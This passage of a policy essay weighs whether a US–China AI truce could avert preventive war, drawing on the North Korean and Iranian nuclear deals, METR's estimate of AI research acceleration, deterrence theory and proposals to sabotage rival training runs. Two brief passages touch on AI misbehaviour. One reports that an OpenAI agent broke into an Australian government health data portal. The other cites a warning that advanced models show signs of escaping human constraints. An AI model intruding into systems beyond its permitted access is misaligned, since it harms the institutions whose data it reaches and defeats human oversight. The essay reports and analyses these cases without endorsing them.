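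The agreement had no end date, but it depended on a construction schedule that fell far behind. Workers did not pour the first concrete for the new reactors until August 2002, and American oil often arrived late. North Korea had meanwhile begun buying equipment, with Pakistani help, to enrich uranium, which offered a second route to a bomb outside the frozen sites. American officials confronted it about the enrichment effort in October 2002, and the consortium stopped the oil shipments. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, announced in January that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and then extracted plutonium from the same fuel rods that had nearly caused a war in 1994. It tested its first bomb in October 2006.

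The United States didn't attack this time because it was busy with Iraq, South Korea's government opposed using force, and North Korean artillery could still hit Seoul. A truce can therefore collapse, and the rising side can immediately resume the forbidden work, without a war if fighting would be too damaging for the other side.

The freeze still had a lasting effect, because the two larger reactors decayed during it and North Korea never finished them. The CIA estimated in 2002 that, once complete, they would make about 275 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for dozens of bombs, compared with about 6 from the small reactor. But the fuel rods stayed usable in storage. AI data centres left idle during a truce would age like the reactors, as their chips fell behind newer designs, while a trained model would stay usable like the fuel rods.

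### What Iran agreed to

Iran had accepted a temporary halt before 2015. In October 2003, after inspectors reported secret sites, it agreed with Britain, France and Germany to suspend enrichment, and in January 2006 it announced it would resume work on centrifuges, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran Nuclear Agreement and U.S. Exit*. Hassan Rouhani, then Iran's chief negotiator, later told a closed meeting that Iran had used the calm to finish equipping a uranium plant at Isfahan. The end of the suspension led to sanctions rather than an attack. But Ehud Barak, then Israel's defence minister, has said he and Prime Minister Netanyahu wanted to bomb Iran's nuclear sites in 2010, 2011 and 2012, and that colleagues or circumstances stopped them each time.

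Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, from under 1 per cent in natural uranium to about 4 per cent for power stations or 90 per cent for bombs. Most of the work comes early, so uranium at 60 per cent has already had well over nine-tenths of the enrichment that a bomb needs. Specialists therefore track "breakout time", the time a country would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. (Building a usable warhead takes longer.)

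The 2015 Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action lengthened the time Iran would need to produce enough fissile material for a bomb. Iran agreed to cut its stock of enriched uranium by 98 per cent for fifteen years and its working centrifuges by two-thirds for ten, and to admit inspectors to suspect sites within 24 days. In return it received sanctions relief that the Council on Foreign Relations' *Conflict With Iran* puts at nearly $100 billion. If Iran cheated, the other parties could restore the sanctions.

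The limits would have lapsed in stages. Caps on centrifuges began to end after ten years, in January 2026. The United States Institute of Peace's *Timing of Key Sunsets in Nuclear Deal* lists the limits that would have ended in January 2031, including the 3.67 per cent ceiling on enrichment, the 300-kilogram limit on the stockpile and the ban on enriching at Fordow, a site deep inside a mountain. Some monitoring would have lasted longer, with checks on centrifuge production for 20 years and on uranium mills for 25.

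The first three breakout-time estimates below come from the Arms Control Association (2021), and the last is what Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress.

| When | Time to enough material for one bomb |
|---|---|
| Before the negotiations | 2–3 months |
| Under the agreement | about 12 months |
| December 2020 | 3–4 months |
| February 2023 | about 12 days |

A 24-day wait for access would have taken up only a fifteenth of a 12-month breakout time. By 2023, Iran could have made enough material for a bomb before it had to admit inspectors. An inspection rule that works at the start of a truce can become useless if the technology speeds up.

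### From withdrawal to war

President Trump took the United States out of the agreement in May 2018, complaining that it ignored Iran's missiles and its armed allies abroad and that its limits would expire. American sanctions then cut Iran's oil exports by more than half. Iran kept to the limits for about a year, and American intelligence still described it as implementing the deal in January 2019. Iran began to exceed the limits that summer, and dropped its remaining commitments in January 2020, after an American strike killed Qasem Soleimani, the general who ran its operations abroad. From 2021 it enriched uranium to 60 per cent. According to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, it built up a stock of roughly 440 kilograms, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further.

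In spring 2025 Trump gave Iran 60 days to reach a new deal. Israel attacked on 13 June, just after that deadline passed and a day after the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, found Iran in breach of its obligations. On 21 June American aircraft bombed Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that the IAEA judged the strikes to have delayed the programme by only months. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, the uranium enriched to 60 per cent probably survived.

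Iran then kept inspectors away from the bombed sites. On 27 February 2026 the IAEA reported that it could not verify whether Iran had stopped enriching, according to PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says its unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*. Talks in Geneva had ended the day before without a deal, and technical talks were due the following week. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran, killing its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Israel's defence minister called the attack "pre-emptive", but neither government showed that Iran was about to strike, so the nuclear part of the case for war was preventive. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and the Gulf states, hitting some data centres in the Gulf, and closed the Strait of Hormuz to most shipping.

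Since then the two sides have made several short truces, and none has settled the nuclear question. A two-week ceasefire began on 7 April. Axios' *Trump announces naval blockade on Iran after peace talks collapse* (2026) reports that talks in Islamabad broke down that weekend, and that Trump said the nuclear issue was the only one that really mattered. In June the two governments signed an interim deal. Iran would dilute its highly enriched uranium, and the United States waived sanctions so that Iran could sell oil at once, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026). The deal left the future of the nuclear programme to two months of negotiation.

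Within a week they disagreed about inspections. AP's *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026) reports that the head of the IAEA expected his staff to visit the enrichment sites, while Tehran said they could come only after a final deal. The Agreed Framework had put off full inspections in much the same way. The ceasefire broke down on 8 July, after Iran attacked merchant ships. Babel Street's *Iran Conflict Updates* (2026), a digest of reports by the Institute for the Study of War, reports that the United States carried out further strikes in November and that the Iranian government still meant to preserve its nuclear programme.

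### Did the deal hold off war?

Supporters of the 2015 agreement argue that it prevented war while it lasted and that abandoning it led to the war. *What Is the Iran Nuclear Deal?*, a background paper, reports that many experts thought full compliance would almost certainly have kept Iran from getting a bomb for more than a decade.

The timing of attacks on Iran's nuclear programme mostly fits the view that the deal discouraged them. Unknown attackers, whom Iran and most outside experts take to be Israeli, killed Iranian nuclear scientists between 2010 and 2012. Sabotage and killings began again in 2020, after Iran had dropped the deal's limits. No comparable attack is publicly known from the years of the deal. The evidence is limited, however, because only 28 months passed between the start of sanctions relief and the American withdrawal, and the lull had begun before the deal, when serious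 talks were getting under way.

The seven years between the withdrawal and the first open strikes are hard to explain on this reading. Iran's breakout time had been a matter of weeks or less since at least early 2023, yet nobody bombed its nuclear sites for more than two years. In the meantime, an attack became less risky. In autumn 2024 Israel crippled Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia whose rockets had been Iran's main means of retaliating against an Israeli strike, and Israeli aircraft hit Iran's air defences. In December the Assad government in Syria, another ally, fell. Iran had lost its equivalent of the North Korean guns aimed at Seoul. The withdrawal let Iran's programme grow enough to be worth attacking, but the attack looked acceptably risky only after Iran's military losses.

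The 2026 war is harder to attribute to the end of the deal. Its declared aims included destroying Iran's missiles and navy, cutting Iran's support for armed groups and, as Trump told Iranians, changing their government. Iran's government had also just killed thousands of protesters. A surviving nuclear agreement would have removed only one of the motives for war.

The agreement failed because the stronger side left it. In Fearon's model only the rising side's promises are in doubt, but Iran was keeping its promises when a new American president withdrew. When the Biden administration tried to revive the deal in 2021 and 2022, Iran asked for a guarantee that the next president wouldn't also withdraw, and Biden couldn't give one. Both sides of an AI truce would have this problem.

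### Did the end dates bring the crisis?

Opponents of the agreement argue that its end dates guaranteed a later crisis, and that the truce paid for Iran to grow stronger while it waited. President Obama gave them useful evidence in April 2015, when he said that breakout times in years 13 to 15 would have "shrunk almost down to zero". (The State Department said afterwards that he had been describing a world without a deal.)

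The expiry dates did not directly cause the strikes of June 2025. The caps on centrifuges had another seven months to run, and the limits on enrichment and stockpiles had more than five years. Nobody can know what would have happened when those limits expired in 2031.

But the expiry dates did harm before they arrived. Trump gave them as one reason for leaving the Iran deal in 2018, more than seven years before the centrifuge caps were due to start expiring. Like Spain in 1621, the United States at first used trade restrictions rather than force.

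The deadline for restoring UN sanctions, 18 October 2025, was less noticed but did more direct damage. Britain, France and Germany used their power to restore the sanctions that August, before it expired, and the sanctions returned in September. Iran responded by declaring void the Cairo Agreement, a new arrangement with the IAEA for restoring inspections. Inspectors might have learned little anyway, because Iran had already shut them out of the bombed sites. Still, the deadline pushed the Europeans to use their last penalty just when inspectors were trying to get back in. Any penalties in a truce should last longer than the limits they enforce.

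The argument about money is weaker. American officials said in 2015 that Iran could freely use only about half of the $100 billion, because it owed much of the rest. Iran kept arming its allies and building missiles during the deal, but its nuclear programme grew much faster after 2018, under sanctions that caused its worst economic crisis in forty years, so a lack of money had not been holding the programme back. Israel and the United States also attacked when Iran was weaker than it had been for years, whereas if the deal had made Iran stronger, it should have been harder to attack. Sanctions relief may have paid for some of the forces that Israel later destroyed, but it doesn't explain the timing of the war.

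### How far the comparison reaches

The agreements with North Korea and Iran limited one side's nuclear programme in return for economic benefits. When the United States left the Iran deal in 2018 and reimposed sanctions, Iran's only response under the deal was to enrich more uranium, which gradually made it a target. If the United States or China left an AI truce, the other could resume large training runs immediately and might do just as well in the race that followed. Both would therefore have more reason to stay than the United States had in 2018, but also more to fear from being second to leave.

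Nuclear plants are much easier to inspect than AI research. Enrichment takes thousands of centrifuges and a supply of uranium that inspectors can weigh, and stray particles on a wall can reveal how highly a plant has enriched its uranium. Inspectors still failed to uncover North Korea's enrichment in time, and after June 2025 they could not account for Iran's uranium enriched to 60 per cent. Inspectors could count chips much as they count centrifuges, but they would have no equivalent of weighing the stockpile, because a developer can copy a finished model any number of times and hide the copies.

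Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. American intelligence thought in 1994 that North Korea might have one or two bombs, but conventional artillery alone made war there look disastrous. Iran's missiles and its closure of Hormuz did great damage, yet the United States and Israel could start the war without risking their own destruction. The United States and China could not attack each other without that risk. The bombing of Iran is therefore weaker evidence of how they would behave than of how a government behaves when it fears a rival's progress and thinks it can survive retaliation. A government might come to think it could survive if it believed that its AI could find the rival's missile submarines or disable the rival's missiles before launch.

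## What rivals expect of AI and whether an attack could stop it

A government worried about a rival's AI would have to judge where the programme was heading and whether it could survive the response, as the United States and Israel did with Iran, but with much less evidence. In the theory of preventive war, its decision depends on how large, fast and lasting it expects the power shift to be, how much of the shift outsiders can see, and whether an attack would work.

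In work for RAND, Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, applied this reasoning to AGI. Clark, in *Import AI 430*, an AI newsletter, quotes their four variables:

- the kind of power shift that leaders expect
- how well different forms of attack would work
- what those attacks would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, counting extreme demands by a stronger rival as conflict

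Leaders face the most pressure to attack when they expect AGI to quickly bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and to give the first state to develop it a lasting lead. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, a state that has fallen behind has time to catch up, and the pressure to attack falls.

Burdette and Demelash analyzed three scenarios and judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. They also concluded that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. A revised version of their study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps both conclusions. Both come from reasoning about scenarios, so there is no numerical estimate of the probability.

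The conclusion about monopolies means that the country in front might be the one to attack, because it expects to lose its lead and so is the declining side in the theory's terms. It would also know what AGI can do, while a government trying to prevent a monopoly has to act on a forecast. A truce signed when one country is ahead would therefore have to reassure the leader that the other wasn't catching up in secret, and the other that the leader had stopped.

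### How fast AI is improving

Governments can find expert support for a wide range of AGI dates. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 AI experts put even odds on AI outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Estimates have shortened quickly since then. The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 that Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, expected AGI within two to three years. His co-founder Shane Legg said in November that a minimal form of AGI would more likely than not arrive before 2028, according to Digg.

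Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, doesn't expect AGI before the 2030s, and thinks economies, armies and governments would then need more than a few years to absorb it (chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He also points out that AI companies have strong reasons to exaggerate what AGI will do, because doing so attracts investment.

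METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025 (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). For the assessment, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data.

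The uncertainty is large. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores on the main index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and adding models from other developers lowers the figure to 1.4. METR says this drop may be because Anthropic's older scores understated its models, which would make recent progress look faster than it was, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

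METR tentatively guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's staff found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that simple extrapolation would put full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors, less than a year away. But much of METR's evidence concerns tasks with clear right answers, and progress on those may not carry over to messier work.

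In contrast, Google DeepMind reported in October that it had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. At the end of November the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, nevertheless called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, The News International reported. A Chinese analyst studying two American laboratories that autumn could have concluded either that progress had doubled in speed or that its speed hadn't changed.

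### How large the gap is

Faster AI progress threatens a rival only if it widens the gap between the two states. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the best American models are some months ahead of the best Chinese ones. Suppose the lead is six months, Chinese laboratories keep to the old pace and American ones speed up by one of METR's estimates. A year later, the lead would be as follows, measured as the time Chinese laboratories would need to reach the American level at the old pace.

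| American pace compared with before | Lead after one year |
|---|---|
| 1.0 times | 6 months |
| 1.4 times | 11 months |
| 1.9 times | 17 months |
| 2.9 times | 29 months |

This probably exaggerates the danger to China. Chinese laboratories also use AI to write code, and if they sped up as much as American ones, the gap wouldn't grow. They can also learn from published methods and from American models that anyone can use. Rendall and colleagues mention analysts who think espionage would make any lead short-lived.

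A new American rule could instead widen these leads. Since 19 November 2026, advanced AI chips have needed a licence if they go into data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Data centres abroad had let Chinese laboratories use Nvidia chips without importing them. The Chinese laboratory Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times. If Chinese progress halved, each lead in the table would grow by another six months, though less frequent releases need not slow progress that much.

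The rule makes a truce harder to design. It increases the loss of power Beijing has to expect. A truce that froze training but left chip controls in place would let the United States restart with far more compute. The rule is mild compared with the 1941 oil embargo on Japan, because China makes AI chips of its own and isn't about to run out.

### What outsiders can see

METR's staff had Anthropic's consent and months of access, and they still found that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, to avoid helping other developers. A foreign government has to judge from what remains, unless its spies learn more.

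Anthropic described its own progress differently in public and in private. In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. The private version put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), its staff agree that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but think those models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Describing 1.97 as less than two hides nothing that could change the balance of power, but a rival that already distrusts American companies might wonder what else they had understated.

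Sarah Kreps, a political scientist who wrote another chapter of the RAND volume, thinks the greatest danger lies in a long, ambiguous period before AGI, when states don't know what their rivals have. She suggests that faster and more transparent development could be safer. On that view, a truce that lengthened the ambiguous period without opening laboratories to inspection would raise the risk of war. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in the same volume that speed is the danger, because competitors cut corners on safety and security. He also warns that a state that believes its nuclear deterrent is about to fail may feel it has to strike first.

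### What governments say in public

President Trump has proclaimed "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisted that the United States will stay ahead of China. If he believes this literally, he should see losing the race as a disaster worth taking great risks to avoid. But his administration has repeatedly loosened export controls on powerful chips, for example by letting Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that Washington hasn't consistently acted as if it were in a race. The November rule on overseas data centres then tightened the controls again.

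In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called this the strongest language on the subject to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The essay might reflect what Party leaders fear, or it might be meant to prepare for talks with Washington or for new Chinese regulation. A government that fears runaway AI has reason both to want a truce and to stop a rival it considers reckless.

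Specialists who study China mostly find little sign of panic in Beijing. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes AGI as rising on Beijing's list of priorities but not as the "North Star" it is in Silicon Valley. According to Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, most reports on official Chinese views agree that Chinese experts don't see a moment of profound strategic disadvantage approaching.

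None of this is good evidence of what Xi Jinping or his generals think in private. A leader who feared such a moment would have good reason to keep quiet, to hide the weakness and to keep the option of a surprise attack. RAND's exercises produced conflicting advice, which suggests that American thinking is no easier to predict.

### Could AI undo nuclear deterrence?

In Fearon's 1995 model, even a large and lasting lead in AI matters only if it changes what a state could win by force. In his chapter of the RAND volume, Fearon argues that between nuclear powers such a lead would change this very little. To escape mutual vulnerability, a state would need AI that let it destroy nearly all of its rival's nuclear weapons in one attack, or block nearly all the warheads launched in retaliation.

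A disarming attack would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden stockpiles all at once. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse, so Fearon doubts that even a superintelligence could reliably estimate the odds of success. The defender can also add decoys, choose positions at random and cut its command systems off from outside networks. A cyberattack on those systems would disable them only temporarily, and the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons. One of Fearon's colleagues suggests that if AI made missile submarines easy to find in the oceans, they could hide in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai.

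Fearon thinks a perfect missile defence is even less likely, because a state facing one could smuggle small bombs into its rival's cities by the routes that drug traffickers use. He points to North Korea, which has 2 per cent of China's population and a minuscule economy, but whose nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. If AGI made the United States or China vastly richer than the other, the poorer state's nuclear weapons would protect it in the same way.

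In terms of the worked example, Fearon thinks AGI would barely change the rising side's chance of winning a war over anything vital. He allows that a country that got AGI first might make smaller gains, such as seizing marginal territory or disabling American forces in the western Pacific early in an attack on Taiwan. He admits he has no answer to an AI that could control the minds of a rival's leaders. He also expects that if AI weakened a country's nuclear forces, that country's efforts to restore them could be costly and dangerous.

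Mueller doesn't dispute any of this, but shares Patell and Guest's worry about beliefs. A government convinced that its rival would soon be capable of a disarming strike could attack even if such a strike was technically impossible. He therefore advises the leading country not to oversell the military potential of AGI, though he concedes that the American government has little influence over this compared with the companies. An attack also requires deterrence to fail, and Mueller notes that leaders tend to avoid large risks that they recognise. Beijing might not want to stop American progress, and could instead let American companies develop the technology first and try to make better use of it.

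Rendall and colleagues reply more directly to Fearon, who is sceptical about defining something that nobody can yet conceive of. They argue that being hard to conceive of doesn't make a threat improbable. Viruses, for example, were hard to conceive of before modern medicine. People guessing whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear deterrent might be like gorillas guessing how human beings could defeat them. This analogy shows that Fearon can't be certain, but it gives no reason to think that a disarming strike is likely, and a government can't plan around a threat that could take any form.

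Their point about speed is stronger. More than half the respondents in the 2023 survey gave at least even odds that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. An intelligence explosion might not leave enough time to build Fearon's countermeasures. But the leading country would also need time to turn its AI's ideas into factories and weapons. Whether the defender could keep pace depends on which process takes longer, and that is unknown.

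Rendall and colleagues still doubt that a preventive war is likely, because officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and it is hard to imagine a state attacking a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. They think an attack would be most likely if the rival's AI were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion, and they note that the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. METR's findings suggest that the early stages of such an explosion could be hard to recognise even from inside the company.

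Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the fear of a decisive advantage is a reason not to race. People who want the United States to race usually assume that superintelligence would give its first owner such an advantage. If it would, rivals have good reason to attack the project before it is finished. If progress is gradual instead, rivals can keep up and there is less to win. A state could race without a serious risk of war only if its rivals didn't understand the stakes, didn't know about the project or thought they might win the race.

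### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 that states keep the peace by threatening to sabotage any rival's bid to dominate through AI. The sabotage would start with covert cyberattacks that spoil training runs and could go as far as strikes on data centres. Fear of sabotage would deter every state from making such a bid. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, and believe it already describes the position of the United States and China.

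MAIM relies on the mechanism in Debs and Monteiro's theory, so it works only if the rival can see the arming and would attack. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) assessed the proposal for RAND in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, and Mazarr later restated their objections. They argue that the threat isn't credible because neither country can hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. There is no obvious point in a rival's progress at which to attack, and intelligence about that progress would rarely be good enough to justify a war. A state that thought it could reach superintelligence before its rival acted would have a reason to sprint. Each side would be close to paranoid about the other and ready to strike on ambiguous evidence.

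Mazarr also thinks that MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards, because it depends on each side being ready to strike first.

The objection about hundreds of targets applies better to bombing than to sabotage, since a single intrusion might corrupt a training run. Untraceable sabotage is also hard to deter with threats of retaliation, though Mueller notes that attacks small enough to hide may achieve less. Threats to retaliate in kind may not deter a state that is losing the race, because it might welcome the destruction of both countries' data centres, which Mueller compares to trading a rook for a queen.

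A truce could set the threshold that MAIM lacks. Brundage distinguishes threatening to act against a state that has broken agreed, well-defined rules from striking when there are no rules. If a truce capped the size of training runs, a run above the cap would be a clear violation, and both governments would know in advance what might provoke an attack. The cap would still set no threshold for progress in algorithms.

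Mazarr himself expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, at different times in different fields, so that no single moment gives one country absolute power or its rival a reason to attack. Gradual progress is probably safer than a sudden leap. But in the earlier example with five equal steps, the declining side did better to fight at the start even though no single step was worth a war, so small steps won't reassure a government that considers their combined effect.

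### Strikes on data centres

Stokes has made the most explicit recent case for preparing to attack. In his August 2026 report for CNAS, he recommends that the American government run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI after a surprise Chinese breakthrough. The options range from diplomacy and espionage to cyberattacks and, at the extreme, military strikes on Chinese data centres, possibly before China had AGI. Agencies would have to work out what intelligence would justify a strike, which sites to hit and how likely a general war would be.

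The summary in the OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents and hazards, goes further than Stokes, who asked the government only to study strikes. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, called striking data centres over their possible future use "the height of recklessness".

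Some of Stokes's own arguments weaken the case for strikes. He argues that AGI wouldn't automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would have to turn it into wealth and weapons and might sometimes fail. He warns that AGI's arrival may be neither sudden nor observable. An American president might then have to order an attack on China, a nuclear power, without knowing whether it had AGI or whether AGI would matter much. Stokes also recommends preparing to steal the technology if China gets it first, which could restore parity with much less risk of war.

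In March 2026, during its war with the United States and Israel, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The attacks seem to have been part of Iran's wider campaign against the Gulf states, not an attempt to slow anyone's AI. They confirm that data centres, which are large and can't move, are easy targets for a nearby enemy already at war. They provide little evidence about a first strike on sites deep inside the United States or China, which could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

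### Whether a strike would stop a programme or delay it

A strike can destroy chips, buildings and power supplies, but not knowledge or hidden copies of a model. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows tenfold a year, which allows a rough calculation of the delay. If that growth continued from the smaller base, a developer would be set back about four months by losing half its compute, a year by losing nine-tenths, and two years by losing 99 per cent. If the attack also cut off the supply of new chips, so that only algorithms improved, recovering from the loss of nine-tenths would take about two years.

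Even a short delay could matter when the leader is only months ahead. Katzke and Futerman point out that the attacker might need only to remove that lead, and might hope to keep such a limited attack from becoming an all-out war. But the attacker would have to expect attacks on its own data centres.

The worked example can show how much risk a delay is worth. Suppose the two sides split each prize according to their odds of winning a war, and a full war would now inflict losses of 0.7 on the declining side, as it might between nuclear powers. The attacker loses nothing from a raid on data centres unless it leads to that war.

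| How long the raid delays the power shift | Gain to the attacker | Highest chance of war worth accepting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 period | 0.018 | 3% |
| 5 periods | 0.074 | 12% |
| Forever | 0.180 | 26% |

These inputs are invented, like those of the original example. A raid that delays a rival by one period justifies almost no risk, which may be why governments have usually tolerated rival programmes that they could only delay. But a government that values life under a much stronger rival at −0.3, as in the earlier example, would attack whatever the risk of escalation.

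A truce that holds gives the declining side the same delay as an attack would, without any risk of war, so a believable offer of a truce weakens the case for attacking first. While the truce lasts, a raid gains nothing unless the attacker suspects a breakout. The incentive to attack returns as the truce nears its end, when a raid would delay the rival further and inspections would have shown the attacker where the sites are.

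Strikes may also become less effective during a truce. If research into algorithms kept making training three times more efficient each year, a training run would need about a 240th as many chips at the end of a five-year truce as at the start. A developer that then lost 99 per cent of its chips could still repeat the largest run from before the truce. Progress would probably be slower without large runs to test new methods on, but Rendall and colleagues also expect that improved algorithms will eventually let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware. A government that relied on bombing as its last resort could therefore come to fear losing that option, and strike during the truce while bombing still worked.

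### Riding out a rival's lead

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should prepare to live through the arrival of AGI, whoever builds it first. Under their RAND strategy, the United States would make its AI industry resilient enough that attacking it would look pointless, and develop ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons. It would not try to win the race or slow it. The strategy is inspired by the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. Mazarr's alternative to MAIM is similar but adds mutual promises not to attack.

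Burdette and Demelash give an example of this kind of resilience. If AGI depends on very large data centres, a country can build more of them, spread them out and harden them, so that its progress doesn't depend on a few sites. Mueller adds that such measures rarely frighten a rival, because bunkers can't be used to attack. But a country pays for them in advance, companies may resist the loss of efficiency, and an attacker can still look for the remaining weak points.

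Time to do this work is one of the main things a truce could provide. Hardening missile forces and networks could remove the declining side's motive to attack, as in the earlier example. But hardening data centres protects a country that cheats as much as it protects a country that keeps to the truce from a mistaken attack. Plan A would deliberately leave data centres exposed. Mueller notes that a country can't maximise both protection and the vulnerability that reassures its rival. A truce that relied on the threat of strikes would need each country to protect its nuclear forces and infrastructure but leave its data centres within the other's reach.

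## What the United States and China have agreed and what has been proposed

In 2026 the United States and China agreed to discuss the risks of AI, to warn each other about serious incidents and, according to the United States, to keep people involved in major military decisions. They have not begun to negotiate an AI truce, and neither agreed to limit how it builds or trains AI systems. Researchers outside government wrote the plans that would limit development.

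### The dialogue and the incident channel

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in San Francisco in 2023 to start official talks on AI. According to CCTV News' *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a Chinese state television report, officials first met in Geneva in May 2024, and Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to hold a government dialogue on AI. A session followed in September during trade talks in the United States. China's commerce ministry called it the first AI dialogue under the trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

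At the Washington summit of 23 to 25 September, the United States and China agreed to hold their AI dialogue regularly. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes the dialogue as an exchange of views on the risks and benefits of AI, and also lists a channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz reports that the American fact sheet contains the same two steps. Neither document limits training, chips or research. The two militaries also promised to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

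The Chinese text set the next talks for November. They had not yet taken place on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). As of 5 December, neither government appears to have announced that they took place. The talks may have been postponed, or officials may have met without announcing it.

It's also unclear whether the incident channel works yet. CCTV News quotes Kevin Rudd, head of the US-based Asia Society, as saying in the autumn that he understood it was already running. But in November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still spoke of the two countries establishing it, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Public statements don't cover who would staff the channel, which incidents would count or what would happen after an alert.

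A government can warn a rival only about incidents it knows of, and companies may discover incidents late. In June an OpenAI agent broke into the data portal of an Australian government health institute. CCTV News reports that OpenAI noticed only in August and told Australia on 10 September. If an American company's agent did the same to a Chinese ministry, Beijing might discover the intrusion first and mistake it for an American attack.

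In a later truce, the channel could grow into the kind of joint commission that went with longer peace in Fortna's study of ceasefires.

### People in charge of military decisions

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in "any military decisions" made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The second rule is narrower, since "major" leaves out most of what an army does.

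The Chinese account is vaguer. In Xinhua's Chinese-language report, Xi says that the two countries should communicate more, guard against AI risks and keep AI under human control. The report doesn't mention an agreement on military decisions, so the claim that there is one rests on the American account. Chinese state media do report the narrower understanding that Biden and Xi reached in Lima in November 2024, that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

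Udinmwen points out that neither side has explained how the Shenzhen understanding will work. Compliance would be very hard to inspect, because the same software can recommend a strike or order one, and the difference may be whether an officer has to approve it. That approval can matter. CCTV News cites a CNN report that an American military analyst's chatbot wrongly identified a merchant ship's cargo as nuclear material. American forces were preparing to board the ship when an officer rechecked the chatbot's finding.

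Human review therefore makes a war by mistake less likely. It does little about preventive war, which leaders would choose deliberately.

Bessent said explicitly that the understanding does not limit competition, and that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The rule on Chinese companies' use of overseas data centres took effect on the day the two presidents met. They are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, but AsiaOne expects that meeting to focus on tariffs.

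### Plan A: a pause with a date

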